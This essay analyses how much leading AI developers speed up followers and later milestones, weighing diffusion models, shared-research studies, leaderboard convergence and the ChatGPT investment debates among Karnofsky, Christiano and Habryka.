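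The AI Futures Project believed that China borrows a lot, so it lengthened the estimated catch-up time from six months to 12. Gan's formula turns the 12-month estimate back into a percentage. The resulting 80% is how much borrowing that estimate implies, and therefore can't be evidence that the borrowing happens. Gan acknowledges that the figure comes from the model and that nobody has measured it directly.

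The group also has a reason to find a long catch-up time plausible. It is a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*, and a pause is easier to defend if China would take a long time to catch up. If China would need nine months after a halt, the diffusion share is 58% and China would need about 14 months with no diffusion. If it would need 18 months after a halt, those figures rise to 94% and 101 months. Few experts could say with confidence whether nine, 12 or 18 months is right, yet going from nine to 18 increases the time China would need on its own about sevenfold.

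### How well do the assumptions hold?

The formula assumes that the follower's own research goes at a constant speed. In Gan's fuller version, computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Diffusion still supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, almost the same as before. But a follower cut off from the leader now benefits from its own growing stock of chips, so Gan's equation for that case gives about 20 months instead of 29.

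That version can also be checked against actual computing power. To fit the 12 months, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research goes no faster than it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. In a separate post, the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI had 5% to 10%, which would give DeepSeek 10% to 20% as much as OpenAI. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so DeepSeek would have 32% to 45% of OpenAI's speed at the same level of capability. It would need 71% to stay six months behind without help. Diffusion would therefore supply only 37% to 55% of DeepSeek's progress, and without it DeepSeek would need nine to 11 months to close the gap.

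This check is rough because it assumes that the two companies use their chips equally well and devote the same share of them to research. But it starts from something observable, and it suggests that 80% is too high for a follower with that much compute.

Gan's result depends even more on diffusion fading as the gap closes. Suppose a follower only copies, and needs exactly six months to copy each model. If the leader stops, the follower finishes copying the last model six months later. T* then equals L, so the formula gives u = 0 and a diffusion share of zero, although the follower copied everything. Fading is plausible for distillation, which tends to leave a model somewhat worse than its teacher, but less plausible for a published method, which a rival can often adopt in full.

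It is also unclear what scale G should use. Suppose the leader fails 10% of tasks and the follower 20%, and a year later they fail 1% and 2%. The gap has fallen from ten percentage points to one, but the follower still fails twice as often. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that two developers' results on any score with an upper limit will eventually converge in this way, even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Diffusion in proportion to the gap would have fallen by 90% if the gap is measured in percentage points, but not at all if it is measured as a ratio of failure rates, so Gan's equation can't hold on both scales.

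Assuming only one follower is a reasonable simplification for a pause by all American companies, but not for a pause by one. If Anthropic alone had stopped in April 2026, Chinese developers could have gone on learning from OpenAI, which was at most two months behind on AISI's hacking tests. The gap between them and the best remaining American model would hardly have changed, and diffusion would hardly have changed either. So even if Chinese companies get 80% of their progress from the American frontier, they might not lose much if one American company disappeared. The 29 months are also not an estimate of what any one company contributed, because an American rival would have supplied the same capability much sooner.

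Finally, ideas in Gan's model flow only from leader to follower. But DeepSeek published its method for training R1, and American companies could read it. Ideas flowing back to the leader don't change T*, since a leader that has stopped isn't using anyone's ideas, but they do change how much credit the leader deserves. If a quarter of what a follower learned from the leader had originally come from the follower's own papers, the leader's net contribution would be 60% of the follower's progress instead of 80%.

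The model also combines two of the three explanations for catching up into one term. Imitation is in δG, but independent progress and investment prompted by the leader's releases are both in a. If a follower bought half its chips because of the leader's last release, Gan's formula would count everything the follower did with those chips as its own research, and s would be larger than L × u.

### Shared research

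A follower can also catch up because both companies benefit from work by universities, chipmakers and other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo explained this effect in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had argued that a company might keep an AI lead long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the ability to take over the world. He then realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

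He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly while the cars go much faster, so the gap in time shrinks greatly.

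A follower's lag can shrink even if neither company learns anything from the other. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and each company gains ten a month, so the follower is three months behind. If public research then raises both to 100 ideas a month, the same 30 ideas put the follower only nine days behind, a 90% smaller lag.

Shared research and diffusion from the leader both shorten a follower's lag, but shared research would have helped the follower even if the leader had never started. A short lag is therefore good evidence of a small acceleration if it comes from shared research, but not if it comes from the leader's help. Gan's model has no separate term for shared research, which belongs in *a* because it would continue if the leader stopped.

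The leader may produce some of the progress that all developers share. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, for example, was public and helped everyone. To estimate how much of the shared progress would have happened without the leader, we would need to know who produced it and how soon someone else would have.

One reader suggested to Kokotajlo that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, which would make it easier for a leader to hoard ideas. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure that this would outweigh the shrinking of leads measured in time.

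### How much progress do developers share?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure shared progress. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

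The period term is the same for all developers who released a model at about the same time, so it captures shared progress. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is what is specific to each model.

Shared progress turned out to be worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first part of the period and the last. Over the same time, the compute used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold. The left side of the equation is called the log-odds of the score, and Mertens and colleagues divided up its changes for two comparisons:

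| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model from a major developer scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company-specific technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Most of the progress at the frontier came from compute. If a follower had started level with the best model and never increased its compute, shared progress would have given it 0.7 of the 2.5 points that the frontier gained, or 28%, and only part of that would have come from the leader. This makes it hard to believe that a follower near the frontier got 80% of its progress from ideas alone.

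But followers usually try to reach a level someone else has already reached, often with less compute, so the last column is closer to their situation. Developers cut the compute needed for a score of 15% by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company-specific technique contributed about equally to that reduction.

These results don't settle how much followers borrow. Mertens and colleagues include "teacher models" among the things that can make one company more efficient than another, so a follower that secretly distilled the leader's model would seem to have its own technique. They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute these models use while reasoning. With those models included, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Their compute figures for large closed models are outsiders'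 estimates, but the main results were similar without those estimates.

The biggest limitation is that the equation doesn't account for why a company had the compute. If a rival bought 100,000 chips in response to ChatGPT, the resulting progress is attributed to compute, just as it would be if the rival had already planned to buy them. The study is good evidence that followers need chips as well as ideas, but it can't separate the progress a follower would have made anyway from progress due to investment the leader prompted.

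### Do developers improve most where they lag?

If followers learn from leaders, they should improve most in the areas where they are furthest behind. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for this pattern in ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They studied 106 occasions between 2024 and 2026 when one of 12 developers got a new top model. They compared the old and new models in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and measured how far the old model had been behind the best rival in each category just before the change.

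A ten-point larger gap to the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (a coefficient of 0.48), after controlling for each developer's usual strength in each category and for general progress in that category during the same quarter. This resembles Gan's diffusion term, in which a follower improves in proportion to the gap.

However, regression to the mean can produce the same pattern, because a rating that is too low by chance inflates both the gap and the later improvement. Suppose a model's true coding rating is 1400, but its early voters happened to be harsh and it got 1390. It would appear to trail a rival rated 1420 by 30 points instead of 20. If the next model is no better but gets an accurate rating of 1400, it will seem to have improved by 10 points.

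Raman and colleagues tested in two ways whether noise in the ratings could explain the result. First, they subtracted the noise expected from the ratings' reported margins of error, which only reduced the coefficient from 0.487 to 0.480. Then they randomly split 116,257 individual votes in half 20 times and rated the same models separately on each half. Since the models were identical, any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be noise. Noise alone produced an average coefficient of 0.099, about a fifth of the original. Those votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but chance in the voting is unlikely to explain most of the result.

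The tests don't rule out regression to the mean in the models themselves. Suppose a developer's models normally rate 1400 in coding, but one is really worse, at 1370, because its training data contained too little code. If a rival's model rates 1420, the developer is 50 points behind. Its next model returns to 1400, a gain of 30 points, without the developer learning anything from the rival. Splitting the votes can't reveal this, because both halves would correctly rate the weak model at 1370.

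Two further results fit this explanation. When Raman and colleagues compared categories within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.949, which means a developer's unusual weaknesses disappeared almost completely in its next model, as they would if they had been accidents. When the researchers separated the gap into the developer's own rating and the best rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The coefficient on the rival's rating was −0.078 (standard error 0.116), and it should have been positive if followers were copying their rivals' particular strengths.

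The method may also exaggerate the catch-up. The 106 changes are spread among 12 developers, only about nine each, so each model noticeably affects the average that represents its developer's usual strength. This makes the next model look more like a return to normal than it was.

Developers may still imitate each other. Imitation that improved a model equally in every category would not appear in the rival's coefficient, because the comparison removes whatever changed for everyone in the same quarter. Raman and colleagues make no claim about causes. Their 0.48 is solid evidence that developers fix weak spots, but it is not an estimate of δ.

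### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Better estimates would need facts about particular followers, most of which only the companies have:

| Evidence | If progress was independent | If the follower imitated | If the release prompted investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project start date | before the release, with no later change of plan | after the release, or with a change of method soon after it | after the release, or with a larger budget soon after it |
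| Chip orders | placed before the release | no extra orders needed | a jump after the release, delivered in time for training |
| Technical similarity | different methods, or ones already public | unusual choices that only the leader had made | no particular similarity |
| Copied outputs | none | large-scale collection, or the same rare mistakes | none |

A start date is useful but can mislead, since a release can also influence a project already under way, as GPT-3 did at DeepMind. A schedule written before the release would be much more informative, and several such schedules would be better evidence than any number of lags. If a follower had planned to finish in October but finished in July, that suggests the release sped it up by about three months, unless the project was already ahead of schedule before the release.

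If a follower trained a model entirely on chips it had ordered before the leader's release, new chip spending prompted by that release can't have made the model arrive sooner. The follower could still have imitated the leader, since a company can use old chips to try a new idea. Anthropic attributes the Chinese laboratories' closeness to both loopholes in American export controls and distillation. Records of how many restricted chips each laboratory obtained, and when, would show how much of its progress is left for distillation to explain.

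Technical similarity is strong evidence that a follower copied the leader only when the shared feature is arbitrary. Two companies that both use transformers could have learned about them from the same published papers. But if a follower uses the same unusual training settings as the leader, when many others would have worked as well, it probably copied them. EleutherAI, for example, openly copied settings from GPT-3. If the leader keeps its design secret, outsiders can't check how similar the two designs are. A similar design could also have come from a former employee of the leader rather than from the release.

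Copied outputs leave traces in the leader's account records and sometimes in the follower's model, which may repeat the leader's peculiar phrases or mistakes. Shared phrases are weak evidence by themselves, because the follower's model could have picked them up from chatbot text on the web. A developer can test how much the outputs mattered by training the same model with and without them. Outsiders who can't run that test could look at what happens after a leader blocks a follower's accounts. If the follower's next models fall further behind than those of rivals that never had such accounts, the difference is an estimate, in months, of how much the copying had helped.

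## Whether an earlier model brings later ones forward

Even if GPT-4 brought its level of capability forward by about a year, later models didn't necessarily arrive a year sooner. They also needed chips, electricity and new ideas, some of which might have come on the same dates whatever OpenAI did.

Suppose a release brings one capability forward by N months and a later milestone, such as AI that transforms the economy, by M months. Catch-up lags help estimate N, but people who argue about whether a company "shortened timelines" usually mean M.

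### Karnofsky and his critic

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a plan for reducing the risks of advanced AI that included having a careful company succeed at the frontier. A reader objected that such a company makes its rivals hurry. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, agreed that this happens but thought the effect was small in a field with many competitors.

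The reader replied that OpenAI then had almost no competitors. Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have sold ChatGPT for longer, and then sold a version of GPT-4 with fewer features. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly because it had probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

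Anthropic may well have affected OpenAI's release dates. Rumours about Claude may have hurried ChatGPT's launch, and GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so pressure to release it sooner would not have changed when OpenAI could build it. The estimate of three to five months also leaves out what Anthropic's founders would have done if they hadn't started the company, and several had been building models at OpenAI. One answer to the question *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is "at least a little", which is easier to defend than three to five months. The reason given is that competition makes other companies less careful about what they release.

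Karnofsky's main objection was that a product arriving N months early doesn't make transformative AI arrive N months early. The reader answered that N is actually a lower bound on M:

| The reader's reason | Karnofsky's reply |
|---|---|
| An early release brings in money sooner. | Investors may respond to how capable AI visibly is, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT before it. |
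| It brings in talent sooner. | The companies already active mattered far more, and they had enough money to work at nearly full speed. |
| Better AI speeds up AI research. | This would almost certainly have happened anyway, so starting it three months sooner should save at most about three months. |
| ChatGPT changed the whole industry. | The question is only when OpenAI released it, not when OpenAI developed the technology. |

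Karnofsky was unsure about the first reply. If the excitement over ChatGPT brought in money as fast as companies could spend it, an earlier release meant earlier spending. But if investors were mainly watching what AI could do, the date of one product mattered little. He guessed the truth was in between. He also pointed out that ChatGPT got policymakers' attention sooner, and any regulation that followed might slow progress and reduce M.

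He is right that compounding doesn't make M larger than N. Suppose AI capability doubles every year because each generation of models helps build the next. A three-month head start then makes AI 19% more capable on any later date, and the absolute difference keeps growing. But every later milestone arrives exactly three months early. If some inputs arrive on a fixed schedule, M will be less than three months.

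M exceeds N only if the release makes progress faster than it would otherwise have been at the same level of capability. Suppose 60 months of work remain, and the release draws in a competitor that would never otherwise have entered and that makes everyone 10% faster. The remaining work then takes 54.5 months, which adds 5.5 months to M. The reader suggested something like this, arguing that one more successful company shows others that it is possible to compete. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a release permanently changes the industry or only brings forward what would have happened anyway.

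### How many weeks did ChatGPT save?

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI before the company used it for ChatGPT. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended that work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. After some discussion, Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka put the delay at eight to 16 weeks.

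They started from the same $10 billion. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought investment varied by about half from year to year and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. He thought it was reasonable to credit the most successful product with $10 billion of that. Christiano was willing to accept this as a 2% to 5% increase in total investment, which he thought would save one to two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

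He didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose investment grows by 70% a year, roughly what the largest cloud companies' capital spending has done since GPT-4. A permanent 2% increase puts investment ahead of schedule by

52 × ln(1.02) / ln(1.70) = 1.9 weeks,

and a 5% increase puts it ahead by 4.8 weeks. If money accounts for half of progress, and the other half would have happened on the same dates anyway, the saving is 1.0 to 2.4 weeks.

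Habryka thought the extra money would go much more directly into advanced AI than most AI investment does, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as important as an average one. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up advanced AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on building it. If f is the share of all AI investment that goes directly into advanced AI, the average dollar has f + 0.1(1 − f) times the effect of a direct one. A direct dollar then has three to five times the effect of the average dollar if f is between 11% and 26%. So his multiplier is reasonable if only a small part of AI investment was going into frontier models and nearly all the money ChatGPT attracted did.

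| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in investment | 2% to 5% | 2% to 5% |
| Multiplier for more direct spending | none | 3 to 5 |
| Time saved by the investment | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 10 weeks |
| Time saved by other effects | up to 2 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Total | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka gave only the multiplier and the total, so the two rows between them apply his multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks. The remaining five or six weeks have to come from his other two reasons, which are the hardest parts of his estimate to check. He thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense, and that some of the extra investment would attract still more.

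Some observers guessed that ChatGPT brought a popular chatbot forward by six months. If so, M is 4% to 15% of N by Christiano's estimate and 31% to 62% by Habryka's. The estimates differ by a factor of four to eight, but both imply that later milestones moved less than the chatbot did.

Christiano also thought the $10 billion needed a large correction, because other products would have attracted some of the same money. He preferred to ask how many dollars a release moved forward, and by how long. If another chatbot would have brought in the same $10 billion a year six months later, ChatGPT raised investment for only half a year. He estimated that a one-year increase would save less than a week, so a half-year increase would save less than half a week. But he didn't think this reasoning reduces every contribution to zero. In most of science and engineering, he wrote, doing things sooner is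 the main effect that anything has.

### What investment since 2023 suggests

Habryka's total for 2023 was probably too high. When GPT-4 came out, the five largest cloud companies were spending roughly $160 billion a year on capital projects, and much of that was not for AI. Another commenter doubted that four technology companies could each spend $50 billion on AI in 2023, since at typical salaries and equipment costs each would need about 55,000 people working on it. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely.

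Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives a total of $150 billion, and $10 billion is almost 7% of that. The calculation above then gives about three weeks instead of one to two. But if the total was smaller, frontier models probably received a larger share of it, which would reduce Habryka's multiplier.

The $10 billion figure may be too low. A comment in the thread, apparently Habryka's, raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Spending has since grown far beyond the amounts discussed there. The five companies' capital spending reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. At the $770 billion projected for 2026, they would spend $10 billion about every five days. If ChatGPT caused even a tenth of the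 increase since early 2023, it would be adding about $60 billion a year by 2026.

Some evidence also supports Habryka's view that new money would go more directly into advanced AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, compared with about 1.7-fold for the cloud companies' capital spending. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that even in 2026, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. So the average dollar still contributes to advanced AI fairly indirectly, and a multiplier above one still makes sense. It should be smaller than in 2023, though, because frontier developers now account for more of the total.

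A release in late 2026 would probably have less effect on investment than ChatGPT did. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To increase spending much further, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, however impressive the next model was.

### If computing power is the bottleneck

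How far an earlier model brings later milestones forward depends on what is holding those milestones back. In 2023, a critic of OpenAI proposed two deliberately simplified cases that show the extremes.

In the first, advanced AI arrives when developers have enough computing power, and nothing else matters. Suppose a company releases a model in month 0 that nobody else would have built until month 12. It didn't have better chips than its rivals. It was just willing to use more of them on one training run. Suppose also that transformative AI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as the world will have in month 12. The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it takes 100 months:

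| | Without the early model | With it | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | month 12 | month 0 | 12 |
| Transformative AI | month 112 | month 112 | 0 |

The early model fills in an intermediate step but doesn't change when transformative AI arrives. In this case, an early release gives people 112 months to study such models before then, instead of 100.

If the release leads companies to build more chips, transformative AI does arrive sooner, but not by much. A release that permanently raises the world's computing power by 10% brings it forward by 1.4 months. To bring it forward by the full 12 months, the release would have to permanently multiply computing power by 2.3.

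### If ideas are the bottleneck

In the second case, computing power is plentiful and progress depends on a series of discoveries, each of which builds on the one before. Suppose there are five, the last of which produces transformative AI, and that each takes 18 months once researchers have the previous one. The leader makes the first discovery in month 0 instead of month 12:

| Discovery | Without the leader | With the leader |
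|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 12 | month 0 |
| 2 | month 30 | month 18 |
| 3 | month 48 | month 36 |
| 4 | month 66 | month 54 |
| 5: transformative AI | month 84 | month 72 |

The whole sequence moves forward by 12 months, so M equals N. OpenAI's critic thought the real world was closer to this case, so he or she counted the three to seven years that a ChatGPT-like product might have taken without OpenAI as time lost before advanced AI.

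But the entire head start can be lost if everyone has to wait for something that arrives on a fixed date. Suppose the fourth discovery also needs a chip that won't exist until month 66. Researchers are ready to work on the discovery in month 54 but have to wait a year for the chip, so transformative AI arrives in month 84, as it would have without the leader.

In practice, computing power and ideas can partly replace each other. Epoch AI estimates that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, while the stock of Nvidia computing power grows about 2.3-fold. If developers' progress depends on the product of the two, ideas account for

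ln(3) / (ln(3) + ln(2.3)) = 57%

of it. Moving all the ideas forward by 12 months, but none of the chips, would then bring later milestones forward by about seven months.

Even seven months is probably an overestimate. One release rarely brings every later idea forward by a year, and researchers need chips to find ideas. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. Mertens and colleagues also found that most of the best models' progress came from computing power. A head start in ideas alone will therefore tend to shrink over time.

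### Did progress return to its trend after GPT-4?

These cases predict different things about the years after an unusually early model. Suppose the frontier has been rising by eight points a year on a capability index, and a company releases a model that is 12 months early:

| | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 108 | 116 |
| Only this model is early | 108 | 108 | 116 |
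| The whole sequence is 12 months early | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| Progress also becomes 50% faster | 108 | 120 | 132 |

If only one model is early, the frontier stays flat until the old trend catches up. If all the later models come early too, the frontier keeps rising and stays above the old trend.

GPT-4 looks like the second row. The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's index scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead almost a year later, at 126.5. OpenAI's November 2023 update, GPT-4 Turbo, now has a score of 126.0, so OpenAI wasn't improving by this measure either.

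Epoch AI also fitted a line to the leading models that did not use long chains of thought. GPT-4 was about three points above that line, or six months early. Claude 3 Opus was almost three points below it. The frontier returned to the line in September 2024, when Google updated Gemini 1.5 Pro.

However, this comparison is partly circular, because the line starts with GPT-4. If scores stay flat for a year and then rise, a straight line fitted to them will pass below the first model and above the next few, whether or not the first was early.

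A fairer test would use only models from before GPT-4, but there are too few good scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an older version of the index that goes back to December 2021, gives GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6 in March 2022. GPT-4 scored 7.2 points more a year later, slightly less than the average gain of 8.3 points a year up to April 2024. By that comparison, GPT-4 wasn't early, and progress was simply slow in the flat year after it. But the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so its score is too uncertain to show whether GPT-4 was early.

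The flat year is still decent evidence that GPT-4 did not immediately bring the whole sequence forward by a year. If it had, a model about eight points better should have appeared by March 2024. The flat year is much weaker evidence about the effect of investment, because chips that companies ordered in response to ChatGPT or GPT-4 would mostly have affected later models.

### The acceleration in 2024

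Progress did speed up later, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the change is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from three days after GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 2024. The change in speed is somewhat clearer than its date. Two connected lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the 17 leading models, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. But Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so the speed-up may have been gradual.

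Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability and found an acceleration in three. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. By September 2026, the estimated rates were 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for the others.

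The change came in April, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but the early date is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause. Scores jumped by about four points when o1-mini came out alongside o1-preview. Because Epoch AI's method required the two lines to meet, they could only represent that jump by bending before it happened.

Investment prompted by the earlier release also fits the evidence. Companies that increased their budgets in early 2023 would have received many of the extra chips in late 2023 and 2024. Models without long chains of thought also improved faster. Their best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but by 11 points in the following year, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The average of six points a year doesn't show this acceleration. Reasoning models can't explain the part before September 2024, although some of the later non-reasoning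 models may have trained on their outputs.

The two explanations also overlap. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought both use a lot of computing power, so the chips that companies bought after ChatGPT may have made reasoning models practical sooner. Epoch AI notes that developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

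Comparing progress on different kinds of task could help show whether reasoning or more chips was the main cause of the acceleration. If reasoning was, the acceleration should be greatest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers during training. More chips should speed up progress more evenly across tasks. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly test mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed none. This is only weak evidence for reasoning, because WeirdML also tests programming and had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

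Even if investment caused the whole acceleration, ChatGPT should get credit only for making it happen sooner. Suppose the acceleration would have come D months later without ChatGPT. The frontier would have spent those months rising by 8.3 points a year instead of 15.5, so later milestones would have come

M = D × (1 − 8.3 / 15.5) = 0.46 × D

months later, as long as the faster pace continued. If D is six months, M is 2.8 months, or 12 weeks, which is within Habryka's range. If Microsoft's Bing chatbot would have set off the same investment ten weeks later, M is just under five weeks, slightly above Christiano's. If investment caused only half of the acceleration, both figures fall by half.

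For Karnofsky's critic to be right, M must exceed N. If ChatGPT brought chatbots forward by six months, the formula requires it to have brought the acceleration forward by more than 13 months. That would mean that without ChatGPT, investors would have waited at least another seven months after seeing a rival's chatbot, or reacted much less strongly to it.
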